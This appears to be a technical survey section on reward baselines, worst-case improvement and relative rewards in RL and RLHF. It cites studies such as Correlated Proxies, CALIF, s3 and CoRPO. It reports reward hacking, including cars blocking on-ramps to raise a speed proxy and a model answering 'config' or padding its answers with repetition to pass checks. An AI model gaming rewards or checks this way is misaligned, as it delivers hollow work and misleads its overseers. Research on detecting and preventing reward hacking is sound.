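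Subtracting the baseline removes arbitrary constants but not arbitrary units. Suppose Y improves on the baseline by 1 under both hypotheses, while option Z improves on it by 5 under hypothesis 1 and 0.5 under hypothesis 2. Y is the better choice because its worst improvement is 1 and Z's is 0.5. If the developer multiplies the values under hypothesis 2 by 10, Y's improvements become 1 and 10 and Z's become 5 and 5, so Z is better. Both options still beat the baseline, since rescaling can't turn a gain into a loss, but the choice between them depends on the units.

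### Outperforming an expert

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, used this objective to train an apprentice that watches an expert but doesn't know the expert's reward. They assumed the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng matched the expert's average on every feature, which kept the apprentice's performance close to the expert's even when the expert performed badly.

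Syed and Schapire instead set up a game in which one player picks a policy and the other picks the reward weights under which that policy does worst relative to the expert. If the expert averages 0.6 on one feature and 0.8 on another, and the apprentice can reach 0.7 and 0.9, the apprentice gains at least 0.1 whatever the weights are. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares badly with the expert. It returns a random mixture of the policies it found. With enough demonstrations, the mixture's value is very likely to be at least the expert's value plus the best guaranteed improvement, minus a small error.

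The gain depends on knowing whether each feature is good or bad. A developer who doesn't know can include every feature along with its negative, but then any difference from the expert's average counts as a loss under some hypothesis. The best guaranteed improvement falls to zero, and only a policy that matches the expert on every feature achieves even that.

Syed and Schapire also describe a version without an expert, which replaces the expert's averages with zeros. This version again maximizes worst-case absolute value, so adding a constant to one feature can change the answer.

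### Safe policy improvement

A hospital or company usually already has a policy in use and limited data for finding a better one. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) calls a new policy safe if it is guaranteed to do at least as well as the old one. The paper assumes that the reward is known and the uncertainty is about how the environment responds to actions, but the objective has the same form as when the reward is uncertain.

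The standard test accepts a new policy only if its worst-case value is at least the baseline's best-case value. In one example, both policies pass through an uncertain stage worth either +10 or −10, and the new policy earns 1 extra point beforehand. Its total is 11 or −9, against 10 or −10 for the baseline. The standard test compares −9 with +10 and rejects the new policy. The baseline would fail the same test against itself. Comparing the two policies under the same hypothesis about the reward gives an improvement of 1 in both cases.

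The best policy may have to be random. Suppose one action improves on the baseline by 1 under hypothesis 1 and by 0 under hypothesis 2, while another improves on it by 0 under hypothesis 1 and by 1 under hypothesis 2. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a coin flip gives an average gain of 0.5 under either hypothesis.

Petrik and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Their practical method assumes that the effects of the baseline's actions are known exactly, which is reasonable if the data came from running the baseline. The baseline's value is then the same under every hypothesis, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best, and the problem becomes an ordinary worst-case one.

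The experiments used a simulated website and a battery for buying and selling energy. On the website task, the method's advantage was greatest when data were scarce, because it kept the baseline's actions wherever the model was unreliable and changed only the others. A policy computed as if the estimated model were exact could do much worse than the baseline.

### Choosing a reference point

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes down as evidence about the reward they intended. In the paper's simulation, the designer wants a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt to grass, and tests the reward on a map without lava. Any penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on that map, so the intended penalty remains unknown. On a new map with 5% lava, the robot samples many plausible rewards and plans for the worst of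 them. It tends to go around the lava, while a robot that takes the written reward literally may drive straight through.

The paper's appendix explains why this planning needs a baseline. Suppose the robot must choose between two actions, and someone happens to define the features so that they are all zero for the second action. The second action then scores zero under every hypothesis, and the first can win only if it is better under all of them. An arbitrary choice of zero has made the second action the default. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that "rewards need a reference point", and they compared three:

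- **The starting state.** The robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain.
- **The average features from the training map.** The robot tries to reproduce what it would have encountered there.
- **A measure of the total reward available across all routes.** The robot looks for a route that compares well with the alternatives under every hypothesis.

The training average worked best as the baseline. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, and they expect the right baseline to depend on the situation. But using the training average doesn't guarantee a minimum result, because a new map may have no route that reproduces that average, while staying put is more likely to be possible.

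*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists maximising the worst-case reward and comparing with baseline features as alternative ways to plan cautiously. According to the argument in the appendix, however, maximising the worst-case reward requires comparing with baseline features.

### Pessimism about human preferences

The same approach applies to language models trained on human comparisons. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) considers every reward model that explains the judges' choices nearly as well as the best-fitting one, and looks for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a reference. Subtracting 1,000 from all of a model's scores doesn't change how well it explains the choices, so without the reference, such a shifted model would make the worst-case value very low for every policy.

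Their algorithm provably competes with any policy whose behaviour the data cover well, but the exact search is computationally hard. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, found a version that is easy to run. They solve

maximise over π the minimum over r of  η · (E[r(x, y) − r(x, y_b)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + L(r)

Here y_b is an answer from the baseline policy, and L(r) measures how badly the reward model r fits the judges' choices. The minimum favours reward models under which the policy does badly, but L(r) is higher for models that contradict the data. A larger η makes the objective more pessimistic.

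This turns into a simple training loss in four steps:

1. Under certain conditions on the set of reward models, the maximum and minimum can change places without changing the resulting policy.
2. For any fixed r, the ideal policy is again π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z, which scores β · log Z after the KL penalty.
3. Rearranging that formula for the baseline answer gives r(x, y_b) = β · log(π(y_b | x) / π_ref(y_b | x)) + β · log Z.
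4. Subtracting this from β · log Z cancels Z and leaves −β · log(π(y_b | x) / π_ref(y_b | x)).

Since π_ref is fixed, the developer only has to minimise

η · β · E[−log π(y_b | x)] + the DPO loss

The first term is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which trains a model to imitate given text. Imitating the baseline's answers therefore protects the policy against reward models that fit the data but score the policy's own answers too highly. Without the baseline answer, the term β · log Z would remain, and its value depends on the arbitrary constant in r.

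Liu, Lu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three answers, A, B and C, where A is the best and C the worst. The only data point is that a judge preferred A to B. DPO can minimise its loss by never giving B, but the loss doesn't determine how to divide the remaining probability between A and C, so the policy may give C half the time. Adding the imitation term, with A as the baseline answer, makes the policy always give A.

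If the true reward is among the candidates and all rewards lie between 0 and some limit R, the policy's shortfall against any well-covered competitor provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. However, the constant in the bound is so large that when R is 5, the bound stays above 5 until there are millions of comparisons. The shortfall can't exceed 5 anyway, so until then the bound gives the developer no information.

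Liu, Lu and colleagues tested their method on two models of about 7 billion parameters each, using the preferred answers in the dataset as the baseline. GPT-4 judged their method better than DPO in 56% and 54% of comparisons, but with only 150 prompts per model, chance could explain both results. On a larger benchmark that corrects for length, their method scored 23.3% against DPO's 21.2% for one model and 15.5% against 15.4% for the other. These gains are small, and the experiments don't test the worst case.

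Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, vary only the last layer of the reward model, which turns an internal summary of each answer into a score. The worst-case improvement then has a simple form:

estimated improvement − b · (distance between the policy's average summary and the reference answers' average summary)

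The size of b reflects the uncertainty about the last layer, and distance counts more in directions that the preference data rarely covered. Without reference answers, the distance would be measured from the origin, which has no special meaning. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) makes a similar correction by measuring its penalty from the average summary of the SFT model's answers.

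Other pessimistic methods penalise uncertainty about each answer's own score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives several of them from one formula. If the uncertain reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the reward to use is μ − σ²/(2β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. A weaker KL penalty therefore means a larger deduction for uncertainty.

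This formula also needs a reference when the scores are learned. Suppose one reward model scores answer A at 1 and answer B at 3, while another scores both at 3. With β = 0.25, the formula gives A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 3. Subtracting 2 from all of the second model's scores changes none of its preferences, but the models now disagree about B instead of A, so A's reward becomes 1 and B's becomes 0. Centring each model's scores on the same reference output before computing the variance would prevent this reversal.

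### Penalising distance from the base policy

A developer may have no list of hypotheses about the true reward, only a proxy that has worked reasonably well so far. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume that the proxy has a correlation of ρ with the true reward across the situations a base policy encounters and the actions it takes. They define reward hacking as training on the proxy and getting a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes under normal driving. Training on it taught self-driving cars to block the on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left other cars waiting to join.

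Measuring gains over the base policy in standard deviations, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

The χ² divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy. It equals the ratio of how often the new policy does something to how often the base policy does it, averaged over what the new policy does, minus 1. A policy that visits half of the base policy's situations twice as often and avoids the rest has a divergence of 1. If ρ is 0.6, that policy's proxy gain must exceed 0.8 to guarantee any true gain.

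The χ² divergence is much more sensitive to rare exploits than the KL divergence. The rare exploit from *Catastrophic Goodhart* has a tiny KL divergence but a χ² divergence of about a million. The square root of that χ² divergence is about 1,000, as large as the exploit's gain in average reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on the proxy with this penalty. The table shows the median true reward over five runs.

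| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

The penalty prevented hacking in every case, though on the pandemic task it recovered little of the possible gain. These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer who can't observe the true reward could not select it. For the language model, a KL penalty did almost as well, at 16.81.

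Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, connect this penalty directly to worst-case improvement. Their hypotheses are all the rewards that have correlation ρ with the proxy and share a fixed mean and standard deviation under the base policy. Fixing the mean does the same job as subtracting the baseline, and fixing the standard deviation settles the units. If G is the gain in proxy reward, the worst-case improvement is

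ρ · G − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − G²)

In the example with ρ = 0.6 and a divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.95 guarantees a true gain of 0.32 by this formula and 0.25 by the earlier one. Both guarantees become positive above a proxy gain of 0.8, and algebra shows that they always cross zero at the same point. Both formulas therefore guarantee improvement for the same policies, but the best policy under one may not be the best under the other.

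In five environments, the new method had better worst-case returns than the earlier one, partly because it trains on the worst case. A fairer test sampled 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The new method had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

### The limits of planning for the worst

All of these guarantees fail if the true reward lies outside the set of hypotheses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if their robot saw terrain only as colour values, probably none of its candidate rewards would fit the true one. Liu, Sun and Zheng tested a variant that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The variant did best when the test rewards used those features, but its performance declined when the test rewards included features it hadn't seen in training. The correlation assumption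 also does not limit the true reward in situations the base policy never visits.

Adding hypotheses makes the guarantee more reliable but can eliminate the improvement. In the opening example, suppose the developer adds a third hypothesis under which the baseline is worth 5, X is worth 6 and Y is worth 4. Y's worst improvement drops to −1 and X's stays at −2, so the best choice is to keep the baseline. An extra hypothesis can only lower an option's worst-case improvement, while the baseline's stays at zero. Similarly, a developer who assumes too low a correlation between the proxy and the true reward can lose the improvement, and one who assumes too high a correlation loses the guarantee. Liu, Sun and Zheng used values from 0.3 to 0.9 in different environments and say there is no principled way to choose.

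A poor baseline also makes the guarantee weak. Petrik and colleagues prove that their policy falls no further short of the best possible policy than the baseline does, so if the baseline falls far short, their policy may too. The baseline also affects which option the developer picks. If it had been worth zero under both of the original hypotheses, worst-case improvement would have equalled worst-case value, and the developer would have picked X.

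Even with a good baseline, caution about unfamiliar situations can make a robot miss good outcomes. The robot that avoids lava would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer, since an answer can rule out hypotheses about the true reward that would otherwise make the robot too cautious.

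## Scoring a system by its gain over a naive procedure

Many tasks already have a simple method that works some of the time. The top three results from a search engine answer many questions, and a language model can continue a story without first planning the next chapter. A developer training a more elaborate system can use the simple method's score as the baseline, so that the reward measures what the elaborate system adds. Speed-up rewards for code serve the same purpose.

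If the developer computes the naive score in advance and only subtracts it, the ideal policy stays the same, as proved earlier. In the systems below where the baseline matters, the developers also used it for something else, such as choosing the training questions or deciding when to give a bonus.

### Gain Beyond RAG

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program looks up documents and a language model answers the question with those documents in its input. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version as a single search followed by a single answer. If the search returns the wrong documents, the system doesn't search again. A search agent can read the results, write a better query and run another search.

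The s3 system of Jiang and colleagues trains only the part that searches:

1. The program retrieves documents for the user's question exactly as typed, as plain RAG would.
2. The searcher picks out the useful documents and either stops or writes a new query.
3. The program runs the new query, and the searcher selects again, for up to three or four rounds.
4. A frozen language model answers the question from the selected documents.

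The reward, called Gain Beyond RAG, is

GBR(Q) = Acc(G(Q, D_s3), A) − Acc(G(Q, D_RAG), A)

Here Q is the question, A the reference answer and G the frozen answering model. D_s3 is the set of documents the trained searcher selected, and D_RAG is the top three results of a plain search for the original question. Acc is 1 if G's answer contains a reference answer or a judge model accepts it, and 0 otherwise. The gain is +1 when only the trained search leads to a right answer, −1 when only the plain search does, and 0 when both succeed or both fail.

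Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter searcher for 20 steps of 120 questions each, then tested it with three answering models on six sets of general-knowledge questions. The table gives average accuracy in percent. IRCoT is an untrained method that alternates between reasoning and searching, here with a 7-billion-parameter model. Search-R1 is an earlier agent that learned searching and answering together from about 170,000 questions. For this comparison, the frozen model answered from the documents that Search-R1 had found.

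| Answering model | Plain RAG | IRCoT | Search-R1 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.5 | 51.6 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.6 | 53.1 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51.1 | 54.0 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

The trained searcher in s3 beat plain RAG by 7 to 8 points, but not all of that gain came from training. IRCoT also searches repeatedly, and it gained about 3 points without any training. Plain RAG searches only once, so s3's gain over it includes whatever the extra searches would have added without training. Running the untrained searcher through the same loop would give a stricter baseline.

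The searcher also did well on medical questions, which it had not trained on. With Wikipedia as the source and Claude 3 Haiku answering, it reached 68.3%, compared with 65.1% for the naive procedure, plain RAG. Plain RAG scored slightly below the same model with no documents, which reached 65.3%.

### The baseline as a filter

The second term of the formula doesn't depend on the searcher, so Jiang and colleagues computed it before training. They then kept only the questions where it was 0, meaning that plain RAG had failed. This cut the pool from 169,615 questions to 70,286. On every remaining question,

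GBR(Q) = Acc(G(Q, D_s3), A) − 0 = Acc(G(Q, D_s3), A)

The searcher's reward was ordinary accuracy, so the baseline affected training only by selecting the questions.

That selection changes the goal, because it removes every question where the searcher could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose plain RAG answers 59% of questions correctly. Searcher A discards the original documents, solves 40% of the questions that plain RAG failed and gets 20% of the others wrong. Searcher B keeps the original documents, solves 35% of the failures and gets none of the others wrong. A scores higher on the filtered questions, 40% to 35%, but B scores higher on the full set, 73% to 64%.

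s3 partly protects against this by starting every search from the user's question. When Jiang and colleagues removed that first step, accuracy dropped on all the benchmarks. The test questions were also unfiltered, so the gains in the table already account for any answers that the searcher spoiled.

The filter may explain part of the system's efficiency, since no training step went to questions that a plain search could answer. But the comparison with Search-R1 can't show how much, because Search-R1 also differed in other ways. Its reward required the answer to match the reference word for word, and it had to learn both to search and to answer. A fair test would train the same searcher with and without the filter, using accuracy as the reward both times.

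### Thoughts that make a known text more likely

A second family of rewards needs only existing text, without a judge or a reference answer. The model writes a thought or a plan, and the reward is how much this raises the probability of the text's real continuation. If the model gives the true next word a probability of 0.2 without thinking and 0.5 after a thought, the gain in log-likelihood is log(0.5 / 0.2), or about 0.92.

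*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to write a short hidden thought after every token of ordinary web text. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), a project led by NVIDIA, used a similar reward in pretraining, when a model first learns from large amounts of text. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) rewarded plans for the next chapter of a novel, using a reward called VR-CLI ("Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement"). The three methods use different baselines.

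| Method | Baseline | Frozen? |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet-STaR | Average over several thoughts sampled at the same point in the text | No, it follows the current policy |
| RLP | Prediction without a thought, by a slowly updated copy of the model | No, it lags behind the policy |
| VR-CLI | Prediction without a plan, by a copy of the starting model | Yes, and computed before training |

Quiet-STaR's baseline is a group mean, like GRPO's, but Zelikman and colleagues discarded all negative rewards because training was steadier without them. In the earlier example of scores of 3, 5 and 10, only the 10 would affect training. Dropping the negative values is a non-linear step, so the proof that the baseline is harmless no longer applies, and Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that it may introduce bias. Accuracy still rose without any training on the test tasks, from 5.9% to 10.9% on school mathematics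 problems and from 36.3% to 47.2% on common-sense questions. The thoughts barely improved the prediction of an average token and helped mostly with hard tokens, such as the name of the theorem that a proof needs next.

### A baseline that cancels out

RLP compares thinking with not thinking. For a thought c written before the true next token x_t, the reward is

r(c) = log p_θ(x_t | earlier text, c) − log p_φ(x_t | earlier text)

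The weights θ belong to the model in training and φ to the baseline copy. After each step, the program moves the copy a little towards the current model:

φ ← 0.999 · φ + 0.001 · θ

Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that a frozen copy would fall too far behind the improving model, while a copy with no lag would shrink the reward towards zero. But their baseline is close to frozen in a short run. Several of their experiments last 200 steps, after which the starting weights still make up 0.999^200, or about 82%, of the average.

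However, the choice makes no difference to training. For each position in the text, the program samples several thoughts, usually 16, and compares each one's reward with the average of the others, which is the leave-one-out method described earlier. All the thoughts at one position share the same no-thinking baseline, so it cancels. In the paper's example, four thoughts have rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30, all worse than not thinking. Their advantages are −0.33, −0.07, +0.07 and +0.33, so the least harmful thought becomes more likely. If the baseline were lower by 1, the rewards would be 0.20, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70, and the advantages would be the same.

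Hatamizadeh and colleagues correctly point out that favouring the least harmful thought still raises the average reward. The comparison with not thinking would matter if the model could skip the thought and receive zero, but RLP always requires a thought. The baseline is therefore useful only for measurement, since a positive average reward shows that thinking improves prediction.

In one experiment, they tried four averaging rates between 0.99 and 0.9995 and got average benchmark scores from 38.8 to 39.5, with the highest at 0.999. They take this as support for their setting. But under the published algorithm, the rate doesn't affect the model's weights, so the differences are probably random variation between runs.

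RLP raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary training on the same text raised it to 30.9. After both models had the same further training in reasoning, the RLP model scored 42.5 and the other scored 39.9. In a separate test, RLP reached 43.4, while ordinary training reached 38.0 with 35 times as much text, an amount chosen to match the computation RLP used. These results support rewarding useful thoughts, but the experiments didn't test the no-thinking baseline separately.

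### Planning the next chapter

The baseline in VR-CLI does affect training, because Gurung and Lapata pass the comparison through a series of thresholds. They measure likelihood by perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. For story information x, a plan a and the real next chapter y, the improvement is

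I = [1 − PPL(y | x, a) / PPL(y | x)] × 100

The reward is 0 if I is below 0.05, 0.5 from 0.05 up to 1, 0.9 from 1 to 2, and 1 above 2. A plan that lowers perplexity from 20 to 19.7 improves it by 1.5%, so I is 1.5 and the plan receives 0.9. This is a stepped version of the saturating rewards described earlier.

Even the small thresholds correspond to large changes in the probability of a long text, because perplexity is averaged over its tokens. In a chapter of 2,000 tokens, reducing perplexity by 1% makes the whole chapter about 500 million times as probable. Before training, the plans did not help, with an average improvement of −0.06%. Gurung and Lapata chose low thresholds partly so that the first promising plans would receive some reward.

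A frozen copy of the starting model writes the chapters and supplies the probabilities. Only the planner is trained, so it can't raise its reward by making the unplanned prediction worse. The training data came from 22 recent novels, and the test data from another four. Each prompt included a summary of the plot so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one.

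People who work in creative writing then compared chapters in pairs. From their choices, Gurung and Lapata estimated a 76.5% chance that a reader would prefer a chapter written with the trained planner to one written without a plan, and a 64.7% chance against one written with an untrained planner. The second figure is the better measure of what training added, but each comparison used only 20 pairs, so chance could explain that result. Across 60 comparisons, improvements in perplexity had a correlation of 0.33 with people's preferences, so a plan that makes the author's real chapter more predictable tends to produce a better chapter, though the relationship is weak.

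A plan can also earn credit for generic advice, since advice that suits almost any novel might make the real chapter slightly more likely. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) extends VR-CLI with a term that penalises a plan for raising the likelihood of a random chapter from another book. This should favour plans with specific claims about what happens next over plans that merely call for an interesting chapter.

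### A floor and a ceiling on likelihood

Likelihood can also safeguard another reward. A program can check whether an answer contains exactly five numbers, but not whether it answers the question. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that combine a request with constraints that a program can check. The usual reward is the share of constraints that the answer meets. One prompt asks the model to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. A model trained on the usual reward replied with the single word "config", which passes the check.

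Their method is called CALIF, for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following. It starts from Bayes' rule, where x is the request, c the constraints and y the answer:

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) · p(y | x)

The first factor is the chance that the answer meets the constraints, which the checking program covers. The second is how likely the answer would be if the request had no constraints. The usual reward leaves out this second factor, and "config" would score very badly on it.

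To estimate the second factor, Yoon and colleagues give the untrained policy the request alone and compute the average log-probability it assigns to each token of the answer. Call this ℓ. Before training begins, the untrained policy also writes two answers to each prompt. One responds to the request with its constraints, and its ℓ becomes the floor. The other responds to the request alone, and its ℓ becomes the ceiling. Both numbers then stay fixed. The reward has three parts:

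| Likelihood of the new answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the floor | Share of constraints met |
| Between the floor and the ceiling | Share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if the answer meets at least one |
| Above the ceiling | 0 |

If the floor happens to be higher than the ceiling, no answer gets the bonus, and any answer above the ceiling still earns nothing.

The floor is much milder than the ceiling. If a prompt has two constraints, a hollow answer that meets both earns 1 despite being below the floor, while a sensible answer that meets only one earns 0.6. The bonus therefore can't outweigh a missed constraint. It only affects the ranking of answers that meet the same number of constraints, which is often enough because GRPO, the training algorithm here, compares answers to the same prompt.

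Yoon and colleagues trained five configurations: two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without written reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter model Tülu 3. They tested them on new types of constraint, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each answer served the request on a scale from 1 to 10. These are the averages:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
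| Share of constraints met | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept quality at its original level but achieved less than half of the usual reward's gain in constraint satisfaction. Some of the gain it missed was worth little because it came with a loss of quality. On prompts where the untrained policy had failed the check and the trained one passed, quality dropped by 2.05 points under the usual reward and by 0.28 under CALIF. On three further benchmarks, which grade answers against written criteria, CALIF improved on the untrained policies in 40 of 45 comparisons, and the usual reward did so in 14.

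A stronger KL penalty did not achieve the same result. On Qwen3-1.7B, the penalty had to be 50 times as strong to restore quality to its original 3.98, and at that strength constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2 to 23.0. CALIF reached 28.8 with a quality of 4.01. A penalty that strong also discourages the changes needed to satisfy the constraints.

### Why likelihood without a ceiling produced repetition

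Yoon and colleagues tested a direct reward for likelihood on Qwen3-1.7B by adding 0.1 · e^ℓ to the reward of any answer that met at least one constraint. They also removed the floor and the ceiling from CALIF one at a time.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average ℓ | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Share of constraints met | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
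| The same, plus likelihood | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the ceiling | 30.7 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF without the floor | 43.0 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Rewarding likelihood directly gave the worst quality. The answers grew to more than three times the length of the untrained policy's, mostly through repetition. The share of distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens fell from 71% to 18%.

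This happens because ℓ is an average per token. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model assigns high probability to the next copy, so each repeated token has a log-probability close to zero. Suppose an ordinary answer has 100 tokens with an average of −1.5. Adding 300 repeated tokens at −0.1 each raises the average to −0.45, although the answer has become worse. More repetition raises it further, and nothing in the reward penalizes this.

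The bonus was small. Raising ℓ from −1.50 to −0.68 increases it from 0.022 to 0.051, while meeting all the constraints is worth 1. But when all the sampled answers to a prompt meet the same constraints, their rewards differ only by the bonus. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which probably magnified this difference, as it does with other small additions to a reward.

The ceiling removes this incentive, since an answer more predictable than the untrained policy's natural reply earns nothing. Without the ceiling, repetitive answers are still an easy way to clear the floor, although every answer above it gets the same bonus of 0.1 and raising likelihood further adds no reward. Removing the floor gives the bonus to almost every answer that meets a constraint, including hollow ones. The bonus then barely distinguishes between answers, which explains why quality fell to 2.16, the same as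 with no bonus.

A ceiling based on one sampled answer can also penalize good answers. If the policy learned to satisfy constraints while writing as naturally as the untrained policy does without them, about half of its answers would be above the ceiling and earn zero. To test whether chance in the sampling mattered, Yoon and colleagues estimated the limits from eight answers of each kind. Slightly narrower and slightly wider ranges both gave about the same results as the original.

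### What a naive baseline buys and costs

The main benefit of these baselines is that they show more clearly what training contributed. In s3 and VR-CLI, most of this clarity already comes from freezing the answering or writing model. The naive score then shows how much of the result was possible without the trained part.

A naive baseline can also set a minimum standard, depending on which questions the developer uses to measure the gain. A positive average over all questions shows that the system does better than the naive procedure overall. On s3's filtered questions the gain can never be negative, so even a searcher that gave worse answers to most of the easy questions would have had a positive average during training.

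The drawback is a weaker signal on questions that the naive method already answers. When accuracy is either 0 or 1, the best possible gain on such a question is 0, so the system can learn only to avoid doing worse. The s3 filter removes these questions, which make up 59% of the original pool, so the system can't learn even that from them.

Questions that defeat the naive method can be uninformative too. If every attempt fails, every reward is 0, even though some attempts came closer than others. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, address this with a baseline inside each search. They built 14,000 questions with a record of the passages needed for each step, and gave credit for

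max(0, coverage now − best coverage so far)

where coverage is the share of steps whose passages the agent has found. Finding the same passage twice earns nothing the second time. The credits for a search add up to its final coverage, so an agent can't increase the total by starting slowly.

Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the final answer alone gave an average score of 51.25 on seven sets of questions, measured by word overlap with the reference answers. Adding the coverage credit to the final reward raised the average to 52.64. Giving the credit to the particular query that found the new passages raised it to 54.34. The researchers had used the same question sets to make design decisions, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new questions.

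The other drawback is extra computation, and the amount depends mostly on whether the baseline is fixed. At the pass rate in its question pool, s3 needs about 5,800 plain searches and answers to find 2,400 usable training questions, but it needs them only once. Its training steps take 5.7 minutes each, against 1.8 for Search-R1, because the frozen model has to answer a question before the searcher can receive a reward. They would be slow for the same reason without a baseline. CALIF needs two answers to each of its 95,373 prompts before training, and then at most one extra pass through the untrained policy for each new answer. RLP has to keep a second copy of the model and run it at every step to compute a number that cancels out of the update.

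## Behaviour that relative rewards encourage

Training on comparisons can reinforce bad habits even when every comparison is accurate. Some of these habits come from the comparison itself, while others come from a cut-off or an easily fooled judge and would also appear under an absolute reward with the same cut-off or judge.

### Reinforcing the least bad answer

Suppose a policy answers a prompt three times and scores 1, 1 and 2 out of 10. All three answers are poor, but GRPO compares them only with one another. The mean score is 1.33, so the answer that scores 2 gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely.

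| Score | Minus the group mean | Then divided by the standard deviation | Minus a fixed threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.71 | −4 |
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.71 | −4 |
| 2 | +0.67 | +1.41 | −3 |

Scores of 8, 8 and 9 would produce the same advantages under GRPO. The fixed threshold gives all three poor answers a negative advantage.

If answers are scored only as right or wrong, a wrong answer can never score above its group's average, so training can reinforce a wrong answer only when there is partial credit or an additional reward. *EFRame* (2025) describes how a bonus for short answers causes this. If every answer in a group is wrong, their scores differ only by the bonus, so training reinforces the shortest wrong answer. For this reason, the paper's experiments use right-or-wrong rewards wherever possible.

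In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often GRPO reinforces failures. They trained Qwen3-8B to rate two solutions to the same coding or mathematics problem. The reward ran from +1 for strongly preferring the right solution to −2 for strongly preferring the wrong one. In one case the model mildly preferred the wrong solution and earned −1. The group's mean was −1.125, so the mistake received an advantage of +0.125. In an early training batch, 18% of samples were failures with positive advantages.

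Their remedy keeps the baseline from falling below a threshold:

b = max(threshold, group mean)

With a threshold of 0, the mistake's advantage becomes −1. Once the group mean rises above the threshold, the method works like GRPO again.

*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) allows some reinforcement of wrong answers but limits it. One version of its reward depends only on rank, so three wrong answers receive 1, 0.5 and 0, and the best has an advantage of +0.5. A cap limits the advantage of any wrong answer. If the cap were 0.1, the best wrong answer would still become more likely, but by much less. *GRPO++* (2025), which trains models to reason about skin conditions, also identifies the reinforcement of below-threshold answers as a failure of GRPO and proposes a correction.

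It's less clear that the positive update does lasting harm. As Hatamizadeh and colleagues argued about unhelpful thoughts, moving probability from the worst outputs to less bad ones still raises the average reward. The proof about fixed baselines also implies that the threshold should make little difference on average. Without division by the standard deviation, each extra point of reward counts as seven-eighths of a point in GRPO with groups of eight, and as between seven-eighths and one in CoRPO.

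The two methods do differ in single updates. GRPO moves probability towards the answer that scored 2, while the threshold moves it towards answers the policy hasn't just tried. Some of those may be worse, but one that the policy rarely writes may score 9. Chung and colleagues demonstrated this effect of high and low baselines, showing that a policy with a low baseline could settle on a mediocre option before finding the best one.

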